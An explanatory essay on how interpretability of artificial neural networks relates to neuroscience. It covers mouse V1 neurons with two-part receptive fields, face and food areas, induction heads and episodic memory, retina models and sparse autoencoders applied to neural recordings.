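The researchers tested 41 million patches of photographs on the twin, and only 0.006% produced 85% of the peak response. No one could run this search on a live mouse, because showing it all the patches would take more than a year at about 0.9 seconds per image, including the pause between images.

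On the second day, the researchers tested the twin's predictions. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the 20 varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, modestly below the 85% the twin had predicted. Two controls suggest that the images had captured something specific about each neuron. Both used images that were closer to the best image than any of the 20 were, but the neurons responded to them less strongly. Random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and patches of real photographs produced 63%.

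Each neuron responded similarly to the varied images, but the activity of the whole recorded V1 population still differed between them. From that activity, a program could identify which of two images a mouse was seeing 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Receptive fields in two parts

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene that affects its response. Many of the mouse neurons had a receptive field with two parts. In one part, the neuron needed a particular pattern in a particular place. In the other, it needed a particular texture but responded to almost any piece of it, much as someone can recognise gravel from any handful.

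Ding and colleagues tested this description by building images from it:

$$I = m_V T + m_F I_{\text{best}}$$

where $T$ is a random piece of the preferred texture, $I_{\text{best}}$ is the neuron's best image, and the masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ select the variable and fixed parts of the field. In live mice, these images worked 86% as well as the original varied images. Images made entirely of texture managed only 31%. Both parts of the field contributed, since the response to the best image fell to 74% when the researchers removed the fixed part and to 33% when they removed the variable part.

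The microscope might have blurred two neighbouring neurons into one, which could also produce a field with two parts. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on electrical recordings from another six mice. They found similar fields, and neurons whose recordings showed more signs of contamination were no more likely to have them.

In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about three-quarters preferred finer detail in the variable part of their field than in the fixed part, which is why they resemble the network's detectors. To find out what this preference might be for, the researchers ran the twin on more than a million crops from photographs of birds, in which people had marked each bird's outline. In the crops that excited a neuron most, the outline tended to follow the boundary between the two parts of the neuron's field.

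They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with plain stripes. Almost all the neurons (99.1%) preferred images with a boundary. The best boundary was a change in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, in angle alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes.

The researchers ran the experiments with birds and stripes only in the twin. The live tests give them some support, because the two-part images that worked in mice usually contained the same difference in frequency. The twin is itself an artificial network, so it may have imposed a typical network feature on the mouse data. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the simulated cells, and it showed hardly any difference in frequency between the two parts.

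In an announcement from the University of Göttingen, where some of the team work, senior researcher Andreas Tolias contrasts the new neurons with simple and complex cells, which respond to edges in brightness. He says that differences in texture or frequency are the signals needed to separate an object from its background. Schubert's team traced the connections in InceptionV1 to units that separate objects from backgrounds, but this role in the mouse is an inference from the images that excite the neurons.

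### How close the likeness is

The units and the neurons are similar but not the same. The 15 detectors make up about 6% of the 256 units in their layer, but a preference for finer detail in one part of the field is widespread in mouse V1. The mouse neurons also need a specific coarse pattern in the fixed part, while Schubert's team describes its detectors as responding to coarse texture in general. Researchers could use Ding's method on InceptionV1 to find out whether the 15 units also tolerate shifts on one side only.

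It is less clear whether the mechanism is similar. Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS map to study wiring, and had usable data on 19 neurons that send signals to 570 others in the same layers. The receiving neurons tended to be more tolerant of changes to an image than the senders. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs of neurons that ran close together without connecting. This small difference fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerant cells combine the signals of less tolerant ones, but it does not show how a neuron comes to have two parts.

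If the mouse's two-part neurons are wired like InceptionV1's detectors, then neurons that respond most to fine detail should excite a two-part neuron from one side of its field and suppress it from the other, probably through inhibitory cells. Neurons that respond most to coarse detail should do the reverse. Researchers could test this prediction as they trace more of the MICrONS connections. It could easily turn out to be wrong, and testing it would meet the whole standard.

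### Whether the network finding guided the work

Successive versions of the mouse study suggest that the researchers noticed the likeness after making their discovery. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2022) presented an early form of the result at the Cosyne conference in March 2022, 14 months after the article on the network detectors. The abstract compares the neurons with Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, but mentions neither spatial frequency nor the detectors.

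The first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, followed in March 2023. Its abstract adds that the two parts of the field line up with boundaries between areas of different frequency, but still does not mention a counterpart in networks. In the April 2025 version, Ding and colleagues ended the abstract by noting the similarity to artificial networks and suggesting that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The published paper omits this claim from its abstract. Its discussion describes the parallel with the network detectors and says only that such detection "may be a common feature".

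The order of the experiments supports the same reading. The team found the two-part fields, compared them with the outlines of birds, measured the frequencies in each part and only then proposed that the neurons detect changes in frequency. The paper's account of these steps never relies on the network detectors. Nothing in the record suggests that the detectors prompted the experiment, although someone on the team of 31 may have known about them from the start, and published papers often make a discovery look more orderly than it was.

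Dario Amodei's appeal to neuroscientists in April 2025 contained no example, but his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) included one. He wrote that a computational mechanism discovered by interpretability researchers "was recently rediscovered in the brains of mice", almost certainly meaning the high-low frequency detectors. He used the example to support his suspicion that the details of how neurons communicate will not matter for most interesting questions about computation.

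"Rediscovered" is a fair word, since it implies that the second group made the finding for itself. "Mechanism" is too strong, because the mouse study found a similar preference for certain images, and nobody has yet shown that similar connections produce it. The mouse result was also still an unreviewed preprint when Amodei wrote.

The finding was not completely new to vision science either. Since the 1990s physiologists had known that some neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond to boundaries in texture or contrast as well as in brightness. Ding and colleagues also cite psychological studies from the 1980s in which people tended to see the area with the higher frequency as the object. The network researchers were the first to describe a cell that responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

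Independent rediscovery is in one way better evidence than a guided search, because researchers looking for high-low frequency detectors might have been more likely to read them into ambiguous data. The case therefore supports the claim that networks and brains arrive at some of the same features. It gives much less support to the claim that neuroscientists learn about brains by following interpretability research, because this team seems to have reached its result without relying on the earlier discovery of the detectors in artificial networks.

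### What the experiment took from feature visualisation

Ding's team depended on interpretability for its method. The search for a neuron's best image is feature visualisation with the twin in place of the original network. The April 2025 preprint states that the search for 20 varied images modifies "diverse feature visualization", a method that Santiago Cadena and colleagues developed for artificial networks and published in 2018. Cadena also co-wrote the mouse study. Schubert's team used a similar method on the network detectors, searching for several images at once that activated a unit in different ways.

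Ding and colleagues took both their method and an idea about what to look for from artificial networks. Some units in image-recognition networks respond to any piece of a preferred texture, and the researchers named some of their mouse neurons "texture cells" after them. To test whether this description fitted other neurons, they extended Cadena's procedure for creating a preferred texture and filled each neuron's whole receptive field with that texture. These images produced only 31% of the expected response. The description was wrong for many neurons, and the researchers replaced it with the two-part description.

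This is closer to a transfer from networks to neuroscience than the high-low frequency detectors are. Researchers had seen the property in networks, it shaped an experiment on mice, and the experiment showed how far it applied. But the idea comes partly from older neuroscience, because a neuron that responds to any piece of a texture is an extension of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell.

### Faces, objects and food

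In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described an area of the human brain that responds especially to faces, but nobody knew whether people are born with it or develop it by seeing faces. Katharina Dobs wanted to explain this earlier finding. Her network for recognising objects and faces developed separate parts for the two tasks.

Dobs and her colleagues, including Kanwisher, concluded that a system will develop specialised parts when it has to do two such tasks well. This shows that experience can be enough to produce specialisation in a network, but it can't show whether the same is true in a brain. The evidence from brains is mixed. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop face areas. But in 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and others, again including Kanwisher, found a response to faces in the usual place when people blind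 from birth touched models of faces.

Food is the more interesting case because the network unexpectedly separated it from other objects. Dobs told The Transmitter that her team had added food expecting no separation, since there was no evidence that the visual cortex had a specialised area for it.

The team posted a preprint in July 2021 and published the study in *Science Advances* in March 2022. In May 2022 two groups, led by Nidhi Jain and Ian Pennock, posted preprints reporting areas of the human visual cortex that respond especially to food. In August 2022 Meenakshi Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher published a similar finding in *Current Biology*. Pennock's group published its paper in a journal in December 2022, and Jain's group did so in February 2023.

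So the network finding came first by about ten months, but there is little sign that it prompted the others. All three groups used brain scans that another team had collected for general use from eight people, who had each looked at thousands of photographs. Khosla and her colleagues used a statistical method designed to find the main patterns in the scans without a hypothesis about what they would be. It found the known responses to faces, places, bodies and words, as well as a response to food, which they called unexpected. Kanwisher worked on both the network and the scans, so the network finding could have influenced the analysis, but the method did not depend on it.

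Earlier brain-imaging studies had also found a response to food. In 2011, Laura van der Laan and colleagues combined 17 of them and found that pictures of food often activate part of the visual cortex. The later studies established that this area responds more to food than to everything else, which the earlier ones had not shown.

Even a prediction made in advance would have been a weak test, because these networks readily separate categories. Dobs's team found some separation for cars as well, but ordinary people have no generally accepted car area in the brain. A theory that predicts a brain area for every familiar category will be right about food but often wrong about other categories.

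Dobs now expects people with a lot of experience of cars to have some neurons specialised for them. Her networks that recognise makes of car also have more trouble with upside-down cars, as people do with upside-down faces. In 2000 Isabel Gauthier and colleagues had already found that cars activate the face area more strongly in car experts than in other people. A better test would be to check whether experts have separate neurons for cars or use the ones for faces. When Dobs spoke to The Transmitter, her team had not yet trained a network on faces, cars and ordinary objects together, so there was no network prediction to compare with the result.

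### A region that a network helped to find

An experiment on monkeys comes closer to the standard. In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues published a study of the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, where neuroscientists had found areas for faces and bodies but did not know what much of the remaining tissue did. They showed pictures of objects to AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, and summarised its activity with a few dimensions. Of the two most important dimensions, one roughly separated living things from lifeless ones, and the other separated spiky shapes from stubby ones.

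These two dimensions divide objects into four groups. Faces are stubby and living, and bodies are spiky and living. The researchers had already located a third set of areas, whose neurons responded most strongly to spiky, lifeless objects. No known area matched stubby, lifeless objects, so they scanned monkeys for one and found it.

The researchers had the network's dimensions before the discovery and used them to choose the pictures, and the scans might have shown nothing. But they also relied on evidence from the brain. Three of the four groups already matched areas in the monkeys' brains, which gave the researchers a reason to trust the dimensions and look for the fourth area. They used a summary of what the network represents without working out how the network computes it, so their success owes little to mechanistic interpretability.

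The result has not carried over cleanly to people either. In 2023 Elahe' Yargholi and Hans Op de Beeck tested the same scheme in human brain scans, using pictures in which shape and category varied separately. They found that category explained the organisation of the visual cortex much better than whether things were spiky or stubby.

### Induction heads and human memory

Language models have a mechanism that brains appear to share. An attention head is a part of a transformer that controls how much information from each earlier word reaches the current one. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic described a kind called an induction head. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. It usually depends on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each word a record of the word before it. The induction head finds the word recorded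 as following "Mrs" and copies it.

In May 2024 Li Ji-An, Marcelo Mattar and colleagues compared these heads with a model of human episodic memory, the memory of particular events. When people read a list of words and then recall them in any order, they tend to go from one word to another that was near it on the list, and more often to the next word than to the previous one. A well-known model from 2009, called context maintenance and retrieval, explains this with a mental context that drifts as each word arrives. In simplified form,

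$$c_i = \rho\,c_{i-1} + \beta\,e_i$$

where $c_i$ is the context when a person reads word $i$, $e_i$ is what that word adds, and $\rho$ and $\beta$ set the balance of old and new. Each word becomes linked to the context at the time. Recalling a word brings back some of its context, which then acts as a cue for other words.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.6, every word adds something unrelated to the rest, and recalling a word brings back equal parts of $e_i$ and $c_i$. What is recalled then has a match of 0.64 with the next word's context and 0.40 with the previous word's. The match with the next word's context is higher because the contexts of later words include $e_i$, while those of earlier words formed before $e_i$ arrived.

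Ji-An's team gave language models text with repeated words and measured how strongly each attention head attended to the words around the earlier occurrence. In some heads, attention fell off with distance much as human recall does, and it similarly favored the words that came after. Removing the heads that best fitted the memory model made the language models worse at using earlier text, which suggests that the models rely on these heads.

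The comparison does not meet the standard. Psychologists had described the pattern in human recall by 1996 and the memory model in 2009, long before anyone knew of induction heads. Ji-An's team compared the heads with a theory of behaviour and did no experiments on brains. They could also adjust the memory model's settings for each head, which makes a good fit easier to get. So far, the comparison has mainly helped explain language models, by using a theory of memory from psychology to describe what some attention heads do.

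To learn about brains from the comparison, researchers would need a prediction on which the two accounts differ. On both accounts, the memory of a word carries some trace of the word before it, so finding such a trace in brain recordings would not favour the version with induction heads. Neuroscientists may still benefit from borrowing the design of transformers, which does not depend on finding out what a trained network has learned. Andrew Lampinen told The Transmitter, for example, that researchers have related transformers to earlier models of the hippocampus and improved on those models.

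### The cases against the standard

| Case | Found in a network first? | Did it prompt the brain experiment? | Could the experiment have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-low frequency detectors and two-part neurons in mice | Yes, in 2021 | Apparently not; the likeness appears only in later accounts | Yes, though it was not designed as a test of the network finding |
| Texture-preferring units and mouse neurons | Yes, by 2018 | Partly, through the method for creating images | Yes, and the description did fail for many neurons |
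| Separate parts for faces | No, the human face area dates from 1997 | No | No new brain experiment |
| Separate parts for food | Yes, in 2021 | No sign of it | Yes, but nobody set out to test the network finding |
| Area for stubby, lifeless objects in monkeys | Yes, by 2020 | Yes, together with areas already known | Yes, and later human scans gave little support |
| Induction heads and episodic memory | No, the memory model dates from 2009 | No | No brain experiment |

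## Using interpretability methods on brain recordings

Ding and colleagues could use feature visualisation without assuming that a mouse's visual cortex works like InceptionV1. Researchers can apply an interpretability method directly to recordings of neurons, or train a network on the recordings and apply the method to the network. They can examine the trained network completely, but must then show that what they learn about it also holds for the brain.

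### Sparse methods for neural signals

Demba Ba's group at Harvard applies its method, DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), directly to brain recordings. DUNL is meant for neurons with mixed selectivity, such as the dopamine neurons that encode both the value of a stimulus and its salience (how noticeable it is). The responses to value and salience overlap in time, so counting a neuron's pulses mixes them together. Ba compares the task to listening to an orchestra and working out which instruments are playing.

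In *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron's firing as a sum of short, standard responses. In simplified form, the number of pulses they expect at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = b + \sum_k \sum_s h_k(s)\,x_k(t-s)$$

where $b$ is the neuron's background rate. Each $h_k$, called a kernel, is the typical time course of one kind of response. Each $x_k$ is a code that is zero except when an event occurs, and then gives the strength of the response.

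Suppose a neuron has one kernel, which adds 4, 2 and 1 pulses over three time steps. An event of strength 1 occurs at the first step and an event of strength 2 at the next. With no background firing, the expected pulse counts are 4, 10, 5 and 2. The program has to recover the kernel, the strengths of the events and sometimes their times from only a noisy version of these counts.

The method minimises a loss with the same two parts as the sparse autoencoder's, an error term and a penalty on the codes. It starts with a guess at the codes, compares the firing they imply with the recording, adjusts them, shrinks them towards zero, and repeats. Tolooshams and colleagues turn each repetition into a layer of a network, which engineers call unrolling. The network's weights are therefore the kernels, so a neuroscientist can plot a kernel and see the response it represents.

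The group has used DUNL to separate salience from value in dopamine neurons' responses, and to detect events from neural activity in the thalamus during whisker stimulation. It also found distinct responses in the olfactory cortex to irregular puffs of odour, and described how dopamine signals differ across the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. According to the Kempner Institute's *Study Introduces Innovative Method to Decode Complex Neural Data*, the method performs well without the large datasets that networks usually require.

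DUNL differs from the sparse autoencoders used on language models in several ways.

| | DUNL | Sparse autoencoder for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A neuron's activity over time | The activations of many units at one moment |
| What it learns | A few kernels, each a response over time | Thousands or millions of features, each a direction across units |
| Treatment of noise | A statistical model of random pulses | Usually squared error alone |
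| How it finds the codes | Many repeated steps | Usually one step |
| Outside information | Can include the times of events | Usually none |

*Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* (2026) shows how much outside information researchers can supply. Its program learned a single kernel for each neuron in the olfactory cortex, using 100 repetitions to find the codes. The researchers gave it the times of the odour pulses, so it only had to find the shape of the response and its strength at each pulse. This is much easier than finding millions of unknown features, but a program that looks for responses only at times the researchers chose is unlikely to discover unexpected events.

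The Harvard group had an early version of DUNL in 2022, before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, so DUNL is not an example of neuroscientists adopting a method from interpretability. Both methods descend from sparse coding, and they share a weakness, which is that a person has to label the components. Ba also asks whether the components found are the true ones. Neuroscientists can sometimes check, for example by changing the size of a reward to see whether a component labelled "value" changes with it. Ba also suggests studying animals and AI systems on puzzles and games, because a task with clear rules narrows down the procedures they could be using.

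### A retina reduced to three pathways

The retina is a good place to start for researchers who train networks on recordings, because physiologists already know much of its circuit. Light-sensitive cells send signals to bipolar cells, which send them on to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, modify the signals on the way. ON cells respond to an increase in light and OFF cells to a decrease.

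In 2007 Greg Schwartz and colleagues reported that some retinal ganglion cells respond when a flash is left out of a regular series. The cells fired a burst at about the time their response to the missing flash was due, and the burst was larger than their response to a real flash. At 6 to 12 flashes a second, the burst came later when the flashes were further apart, so the retina must keep some trace of the rhythm.

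Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, trained a three-layer network to predict the firing of salamander retinal ganglion cells. Each of the first two layers has eight types of unit, repeated across the image. The retinas viewed 50 minutes of natural images, which changed every second and jittered as they would with small eye movements. The network's predictions were nearly as accurate as the cells' variability allows. When the researchers showed the network a regular series of flashes and left one out, it produced the extra burst that real ganglion cells fire, although its training included no such flashes. A network trained on random flicker did not produce this burst.

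Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, had already taken apart an earlier version of this network. They began by calculating how much each unit in the first layer contributed to the output, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$A_i = z_i \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}\right|_{\alpha s} d\alpha$$

Here $r$ is the predicted firing rate, $s$ is the stimulus, $z_i$ is unit $i$'s response to $s$, and $A_i$ is the unit's contribution. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the stimulus goes from a grey screen to full strength, and the integral averages the unit's effect on the output along the way. The contributions of all the units add up to $r$.

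A small example shows why they averaged. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 2)$, and the full stimulus gives $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the output is 2. At a grey screen, a small change in either unit has no effect, so neither would get any credit. At full strength, each has an effect of 1, so they would get credit of 3 and 1, which is twice the output in total. The output is above zero for the second half of the path from grey screen to full stimulus, so the average effect is 0.5 and the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2.

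The first layer has eight types of unit, with 36 × 36 of each, or 10,368 units in total. A flash fills the whole field of view, so all the units of one type respond to it identically, and Tanaka and colleagues could add up their contributions to get one number for each type. They then built a much smaller network from the three types that mattered most for this response, with one OFF pathway and two ON pathways.

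The OFF pathway produced the small response to each flash, and the two ON pathways produced the burst after the last flash. One ON pathway peaks early but fades slowly, so the effects of several flashes add up when they come quickly. The other peaks later and fades fast, so its response depends only on the last flash. The early pathway therefore contributes more after a fast series, and the burst peaks sooner than it does after a slow series, when the late pathway dominates.

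Earlier theories had explained less. One proposed that bipolar cells oscillate at a rate that adapts to the flashes, but recordings from these cells suggest that they do not. Another combined ON and OFF pathways, but in that model, changing the flash rate shifted only the start of the burst, not its peak.

### Whether the retina uses the same pathways

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether the network's internal units resemble real cells. They showed the same flickering pattern to the network and to other retinas, in which they recorded from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells. For each cell, they found the most similar of the network's 16 types of internal unit. These matches were about as close as the best matches between two recorded cells, even though the network had been trained only on ganglion cells.

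Few researchers have such direct evidence about the inside of a digital twin. But the evidence concerns what the cells respond to, and two cells can respond alike while playing different roles in a circuit. The recordings were also mostly of OFF cells. The network is also structurally simpler than the retina. It has no loops and uses only the last 400 milliseconds of input, and one unit can excite some units and inhibit others, which retinal cells rarely do.

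The proposed mechanism also changed between the two papers. In the 2023 analysis, two of the three pathways were OFF and one was ON. The timing of the burst still depended on the balance between two pathways, but one of these was now OFF. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because Tanaka and colleagues named each pathway after its overall effect on the ganglion cell, which can differ from the response of the first-layer unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built a small network from their own three pathways that also reproduced the main features of the response, so at least two different combinations of pathways can produce them.

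The team also revised its explanation of why ganglion cells respond sooner to a stronger stimulus. Tanaka and colleagues had attributed this to a fast OFF pathway followed by inhibition from a slow ON pathway. In the later analysis, inhibition cut the response short within both pathways. This explanation better fits an older experiment in which the cells still responded sooner to stronger stimuli after researchers blocked the ON pathway with a drug.

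An experiment published in 2024 raises a more serious problem for the account of the missing flash. *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* (Ebert, Buffet and colleagues) found that the burst came at a constant delay after the missing flash over a wide range of flash rates, but that the delay was no longer constant without inhibition. The paper attributes the timing to inhibitory synapses that weaken with repeated use. Fast flashes weaken such a synapse more than slow ones, so its strength also reflects the flash rate. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a 2025 review of amacrine cells, says the timing depends on amacrine cells that use the chemical messenger glycine. Nobody has identified the specific cells, and the evidence that weakening synapses are responsible comes partly from modelling.

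The network's weights stay fixed while it responds, so nobody could have found a weakening synapse inside it. The two accounts might both be partly right, since earlier drug experiments suggest that the response also needs ON bipolar cells. But the network reproduced the shift in timing without a weakening synapse, which the retina seems to use. In *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021) modelled the retina with a network that has recurrent connections, and found that these connections were important for predicting responses to natural scenes. Networks with quite different internal structures can evidently fit retinal recordings well, which is another reason for caution.

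Tanaka and colleagues suggested making such results more trustworthy by reducing many networks with different designs and starting points and checking whether the same pathways keep appearing. If they do, the explanation does not depend on one training run, but all the networks could still lack the same ingredient.

### A sparse autoencoder inside POYO+

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied a more recent interpretability method to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The recordings were made with calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow. POYO+ predicts what a mouse saw or did from its neural activity, the reverse of what a digital twin does.

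Just before its output, POYO+ represents each moment with 64 numbers. Freeman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to express these as a combination of 192 features, with only the 20 strongest active at once. The best version reconstructed the original numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.885. The researchers then ran POYO+ with the autoencoder in place, using data from mice that had watched stripes drift in one of eight directions at one of five speeds.

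| Measure | POYO+ alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the stripes (chance is 12.5%) | About 45% correct | Over 40% correct |
| Speed of the stripes (chance is 20%) | About 45% correct | Over 40% correct |
| Mouse's running speed, $R^2$ | About 0.57 | About 0.52 |
| Share of stimuli that strongly activate the median unit or feature | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last row shows the main gain in interpretability, but a lot of overlap remains. The median feature still responded to about 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and speed.

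Freeman and colleagues also switched off features tuned to one direction, which made POYO+ worse mainly at recognising that direction. POYO+ had not been trained to identify types of neuron, but a simple classifier could use its features to recognise two kinds of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP. Switching off the features linked to SST neurons lowered the classifier's accuracy for SST from 0.73 to 0.56 and had no significant effect on its accuracy for VIP. One reason accuracy for SST did not fall further is that some features carried information about both types.

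The researchers had chosen those features because they helped to identify SST neurons, so removing them was bound to make SST neurons harder to identify. The more informative finding is that removing them did not affect the identification of VIP neurons. Each mouse in the dataset also has only one type of neuron labelled, so an "SST feature" might reflect some other difference between the recordings.

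In another test, the features linked to VIP neurons had more negative weights in a classifier for direction than those linked to SST neurons. The result held across eight separately trained autoencoders, which is valuable because retraining an autoencoder can produce different features. Freeman and colleagues had predicted it from earlier findings that VIP neurons are strongly tuned to direction and that many directions inhibit them. But a negative weight in a classifier is only indirect evidence about inhibition in a brain.

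Even perfect features would mainly explain how POYO+ decodes neural activity, because the mouse's brain might not use the same information as the decoder. The work is more immediately relevant to devices that decode brain activity, since engineers may want to know what information the decoder relies on or remove private information from it.

### Large digital twins and tests on live animals

Digital twins have become much larger. In April 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a twin of mouse visual cortex with a core trained on data from several mice. They could fit it to a new mouse with little extra data, and it predicted responses to kinds of stimuli missing from its training, such as moving dots. The values it learned for each neuron also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type. This hints that a twin's internal values can reflect real structure, although different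 types of neuron respond differently, which might be enough to explain the result.

Another team built twins of macaque neurons in V1 and a later visual area, V4, and used them to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs. Showing a monkey that many photographs at the speed of the team's experiments would take about 47 hours without a break. The researchers looked for the images that most increased each neuron's firing and those that most reduced it. Many neurons were each excited by one specific feature and suppressed by another. The twins were less reliable in V4, where their predictions met the team's standard for accuracy for 52% of neurons, compared with 98% in V1.

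These researchers used the twin as a stand-in for the animal and did not need to know how it worked inside. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) distinguishes what a neuron encodes, why it does so and how the circuit produces the response. A twin that predicts accurately can help show what a neuron encodes, even if the twin's mechanism is wrong. Tanaka and colleagues wanted to know how the circuit produces the response, which requires a twin that works like the retina inside.

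Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* raises the concern that part of an image optimised for a twin may excite only the twin. This could mislead researchers even about what a neuron detects. Suppose a neuron responds only to an edge, $a$, but edges in the training photographs usually came with a shadow, $b$. The twin might learn $0.8a + 0.2b$ instead of $a$, and its best image would then contain both. The real neuron would respond strongly to that image because of the edge, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it detects shadows.

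Tests on live animals can resolve this doubt if they include altered versions of the image as well as the complete one. In the example, the twin predicts that removing the shadow will lower the response by 20%, but the neuron's response will not change. Ding and colleagues did this kind of test in mice by removing parts of their images, so their description of what the neurons prefer is better supported than it would be by the best images alone.

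No test with images can settle how the response arises, however, because two circuits can give the same response to every image. Let $a$ and $b$ be two signals that are never negative, and suppose a neuron responds to the difference between them, whichever is larger. One circuit could use two intermediate cells:

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Another could add the two signals and use a single inhibitory cell, whose activity equals the smaller of them:

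$$r = a + b - 2\min(a,b)$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, both circuits respond with 2. If both signals are 1, both circuits respond with 0, but the intermediate cells in the first are silent while the inhibitory cell in the second is active. An experimenter could tell the circuits apart by recording from those cells. This is why the recordings from bipolar and amacrine cells, and the experiment that blocked inhibition, reveal more about the retina's mechanism than correctly predicting its responses to another thousand images would.

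### From mechanism to brain and back

The preprint *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes a framework for this kind of work with two routes. In the first, from mechanism to brain, researchers find out how a network computes something and use the answer to form a hypothesis about neurons. In the second, from brain to mechanism, they start with a known match between a network and a brain, then use interpretability to find the parts of the network that could be carrying out a computation similar to the brain's. Findings on each side are meant to narrow the explanations researchers consider on the other. When a model and the data disagree, researchers revise both the analysis of the network and the hypothesis about the brain.

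The retina work used a mechanism found in a network to form a testable hypothesis about the brain. Ebert's experimental results conflict with that hypothesis, which should lead to a revision. Modellers could add weakening synapses to the network, train it again and see whether the same three pathways still matter. Members of the Stanford team have begun building retina models with synapses that change over time, though for effects slower than the response to a missing flash.

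Working from brain recordings to a mechanism is less secure because a network may match the recordings by using a shortcut. Even a careful analysis of the matching units might then explain only the shortcut. Researchers could reduce this risk by starting with matches that still hold for images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with elephant skin.

The framework is useful mainly because it makes researchers specify which part of a model corresponds to which part of a circuit, so that an experiment can prove them wrong. Researchers who use it still need to look inside the brain.

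### Methods that need full access

Several of the most informative interpretability methods cannot be used on a living brain, because they require complete measurements or exact control.

| Method | What it requires | Closest option for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a circuit from its weights | The sign and strength of every connection | A connectome with estimated strengths |
| Exact feature visualisation and integrated gradients | The effect of any small change on the output | The same calculation on a digital twin |
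| Patching a whole layer | Saving every activation and imposing it on another run | Stimulating tens of chosen neurons with light |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | All the inputs and outputs of each layer | The same analysis of a digital twin |
| Editing or replacing a circuit | Control of individual weights | No close equivalent |
| Comparison with random weights | An untrained copy of the same design | No close equivalent |

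Patching is also harder in a brain because an animal's brain is never in exactly the same state twice. In a network, researchers can run the same input with and without the patch and be sure that any difference comes from the patch. In an animal, they have to average over many trials, and the animal may learn or tire in the meantime.

Researchers can use probes, tuning curves and sparse methods on brains because these methods need only recorded activity. However, an incomplete recording can make different features indistinguishable. Suppose two features correspond to the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) across three neurons. An electrode that reaches only the first neuron will record 1 for both, and no sparse autoencoder could separate them from that recording, however much data it had. Adding a recording of either of the other two neurons would be enough to tell them apart.
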